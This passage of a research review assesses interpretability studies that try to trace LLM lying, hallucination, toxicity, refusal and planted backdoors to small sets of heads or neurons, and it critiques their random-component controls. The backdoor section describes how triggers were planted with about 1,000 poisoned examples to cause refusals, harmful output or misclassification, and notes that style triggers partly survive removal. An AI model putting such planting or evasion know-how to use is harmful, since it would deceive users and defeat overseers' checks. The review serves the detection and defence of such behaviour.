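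The heads may carry the instruction to lie rather than produce the lie. Other experiments in the paper suggest that the model picks up words such as "lie" from the prompt in layers 11 and 12, and that around layer 13 this information reaches the position where the answer begins. Heads that carry instructions of any kind from the prompt to the answer would pass the test. To check this, a researcher could zero the same 12 heads and ask the model to answer in French or in rhyme. If it ignored those requests too, the heads would be a poor target for monitoring dishonesty. The check would also need a comparison with random sets of 12 heads from the same layers, which the paper does not show beside its result.

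*Representations in Motion* (2026) reports a separate study of lying in which patching single heads had the largest effects in layers 13 to 15. A researcher could specify the heads in those layers as a family, then test them on lies the model was not told to tell, such as when it has an incentive to mislead a customer.

### Hallucination neurons and a second look

A model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were fact. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, trained a simple classifier to predict from MLP neuron activity whether an answer was a hallucination. A penalty pushed the classifier to use few neurons, and across six models it kept between 0.001 and 0.035 percent of the MLP neurons. On trivia questions, these classifiers were 14 to 20 percentage points more accurate than classifiers trained on equal numbers of random neurons. The advantage mostly carried over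 to other questions, but on questions about invented things in Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was 43 percent accurate with the chosen neurons and 51 percent accurate with random ones.

Gao and colleagues also strengthened and weakened the neurons' activity to test whether it causes behaviour as well as predicting it. Stronger activity generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to objections and obey harmful instructions. This is close to a test of a named family, because they had chosen the neurons for their link to hallucination, not to these four behaviours. But their plots of these results include no random neurons for comparison, so readers cannot tell whether amplifying any active neurons would have had the same effect.

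Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They confirmed that a few neurons can predict hallucination, then zeroed those neurons while the models answered 500 questions.

| Correct answers | No change | Chosen neurons zeroed | Random neurons in the same layers zeroed |
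|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia (9 neurons) | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical (7 neurons) | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues call both effects significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026), but their tests compare zeroing the chosen neurons with leaving the model unchanged. In Gemma, zeroing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point more than zeroing random ones. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons changed accuracy more than zeroing the chosen ones did, and in the opposite direction.

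It is also surprising that zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy, since this should have raised accuracy if they caused hallucination. Doubling their activity lowered accuracy too, which suggests that any disturbance to them does slight damage. These results weaken the idea that hallucination depends on these few neurons. They do not refute Gao and colleagues' claim about compliance, because the second study measured only accuracy.

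The selection of neurons was also unstable. Of the 22 neurons chosen in Gemma across three sets of questions, the activity of 19 closely tracked that of a neuron outside the group, so the classifier could have picked a substitute. No neuron was chosen for all three sets, but the lists for trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons, when about 0.0002 would be expected by chance. Classifiers trained on one set of questions also worked to some extent on the others, even where their neurons did not overlap. The search probably returns a few of many neurons that carry the same signal.

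### Toxicity, bias and borrowed components

For toxicity, the study by Basile and colleagues described in the first section is the closest to a named-family test. They used toxic words to label the heads, so the family was not fully independent of the behaviour, but they did not select heads by the size of their effect.

For social bias, Alam's test of a published rule for finding the responsible heads was negative.

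*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found that intervening on neurons linked to a model's remarks that it might be being tested changed its refusal rate by 10 percentage points, compared with 2 points for matched random neurons. Because the neurons were chosen for a different behaviour, they are close to a pre-specified set for refusal, though the set is large, at 30,000 neurons.

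### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that a hidden trigger sets off. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) planted three kinds in two models with about 8 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model refuse an ordinary request, produce harmful content or misclassify a news article. Each backdoor took only 1,000 training examples, a tenth of which contained the trigger.

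The researchers then gave every neuron an on-off switch and trained the switches to find a small set of neurons whose removal would disable the backdoor and leave other behaviour intact. Their definition of a neuron includes the outputs of attention matrices as well as MLPs. Removing 0.08 to 0.42 percent of neurons reduced the backdoors' success rate from 86-100 percent to 0-15 percent. Scores on a mathematics test changed by at most six points.

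Targeting the neurons was less effective on new data. In the Llama model, the misclassification backdoor, which responded to articles rewritten as poetry, still worked on 30 percent of articles from another news source. Its trigger is a style rather than a fixed phrase, which may give the model more ways to recognise it.

The number of neurons also depends on whether the goal is to disable a backdoor or to find a set that can run it alone. Removing 0.42 percent of neurons in Llama and 0.18 percent in Qwen was enough to disable the backdoor that caused refusals. A set that could run it alone required 1.7 percent of neurons in Llama and about 7 percent in Qwen. Anyone reporting the share of a network that a backdoor occupies therefore needs to specify which of these they measured.

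### The studies side by side

The table gives the main result of each study that removed or changed particular components, except for Gao and colleagues, whose controlled result is a prediction.

| Behaviour and study | Components | Chosen before or after | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of hateful requests, Eswar and colleagues | 2% of weight rows | After | Three layer-matched random sets | 81% refusals; 27% with random rows |
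| Wording of refusals, Liu and colleagues | 0.014% of MLP neurons | After | Random neurons in the same layers | Margin down 57% on new prompts; random 0.2% |
| Refusal, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* | 30,000 neurons | Before, for another behaviour | Matched random neurons | Changed by 10 points; random 2 |
| Backing down, Liu and colleagues | 0.014% of MLP neurons | After | None shown with the result | From 37% to 0% |
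| Lying on instruction, Huan and colleagues | 1.2% of heads | After | None shown with the result | Down to the rate of honest mistakes |
| Hallucination, Gao and colleagues | 0.001–0.035% of MLP neurons | After | Equal number of random neurons | Predictions 14–20 points more accurate |
| Hallucination, Cavus and colleagues | 0.003% of MLP neurons | After | Random neurons in the same layers | Accuracy down 2.4 points; random 1.4 |
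| Toxicity, Basile and colleagues | 32 heads | Before, by vocabulary | Random heads | Toxic text down 34–51% |
| Social bias, Alam | Heads picked by a published rule | After | Held-out questions | No reduction |
| Backdoors, Yu and colleagues | 0.08–0.42% of neurons | After | None in the main text | Success down to 0–15% |

None of these studies clearly meets every condition of the test. Only two chose their components using something other than the behaviour in the table, and neither found an effect close to the whole behaviour. Liu, Gao, Cavus, Alam, Yu and their colleagues used fresh questions or prompts for at least some of their results. Eswar and colleagues also tried fresh requests, but chose their settings using the same refusal rates they reported.

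Few of the studies would pass the specificity check that stopped Huang from calling five influential heads "copying heads". Yu and colleagues showed that removing a backdoor left general ability almost intact, but Eswar and colleagues found serious damage when they made the same kind of measurement. In Liu and colleagues' study of backing down, a second behaviour revealed what the neurons do.

The largest effects in the table come from studies that used the behaviour itself to search for components. Selecting components this way would produce larger effects, but the studies also differ in models, units and scores, so the table cannot show how much of the difference is due to selection.

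### Planted and naturally arising behaviour

Yu and colleagues applied the same kind of search to a planted backdoor and to the refusals that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had learned in its original safety training, so their results allow a rough check on whether planted behaviours are more concentrated than others.

| Units searched | Planted backdoor: share removed | Share of backdoor lost | Learned refusal: share removed | Share of refusals lost |
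|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons only | 0.42% | 100% | 0.32% | 96% |
| Heads only | 3.61% | 93% | 8.89% | 60% |
| Heads and neurons | 1.37% and 0.59% | 99% | 3.03% and 0.79% | 97% |

The backdoor is clearly more concentrated than refusal when measured in attention heads, but not when measured in neurons, where the 0.32 percent for refusal is within the range of the six backdoors. The sizes of the sets also depend on how strongly the search penalised large ones, and the study does not compare them with random sets.

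Hallucination is a better example of harm that arises by itself than the backdoor or refusal. The backdoor links one fixed phrase to one fixed answer. Developers trained refusal deliberately, and it has to cover many kinds of request. For hallucination, Cavus and colleagues found that the neurons they chose had hardly more effect than random ones. But they chose neurons for how well they predicted the behaviour, whereas Yu and colleagues optimised directly for stopping it. Yu and colleagues' method might have found neurons with a stronger effect on hallucination too.

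Emergent misalignment falls between the two categories because researchers plant the bad advice but not the broader harm that follows. It depended largely on a few heads in two of the three models described earlier.

A planted behaviour also may not depend on the weights that training changed. Liu and colleagues compared a Qwen model before and after its instruction training and found that all the larger weight changes were in the attention matrices, while the neurons they had linked to refusal were in the MLPs. They suggest that training redirected signals through neurons that already existed. If so, a planted behaviour can share components with natural ones, and how concentrated it is may depend on what the model could already do.

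A fairer comparison would use one behaviour in one model. A researcher could plant sycophancy in a chat model with a trigger word, as in the positive control described earlier, and compare it with the sycophancy the model shows without the word. She would adjust the training until both occurred at the same rate, then use the same questions and search method to find the smallest set of components that halves each behaviour on held-out questions. Repeating this with several trigger words and training seeds would show how much the set sizes vary. If the set for planted sycophancy were consistently half the size of the set for natural sycophancy, she would have to plant weaker or more widely spread circuits as positive controls before trusting a null result for natural sycophancy.
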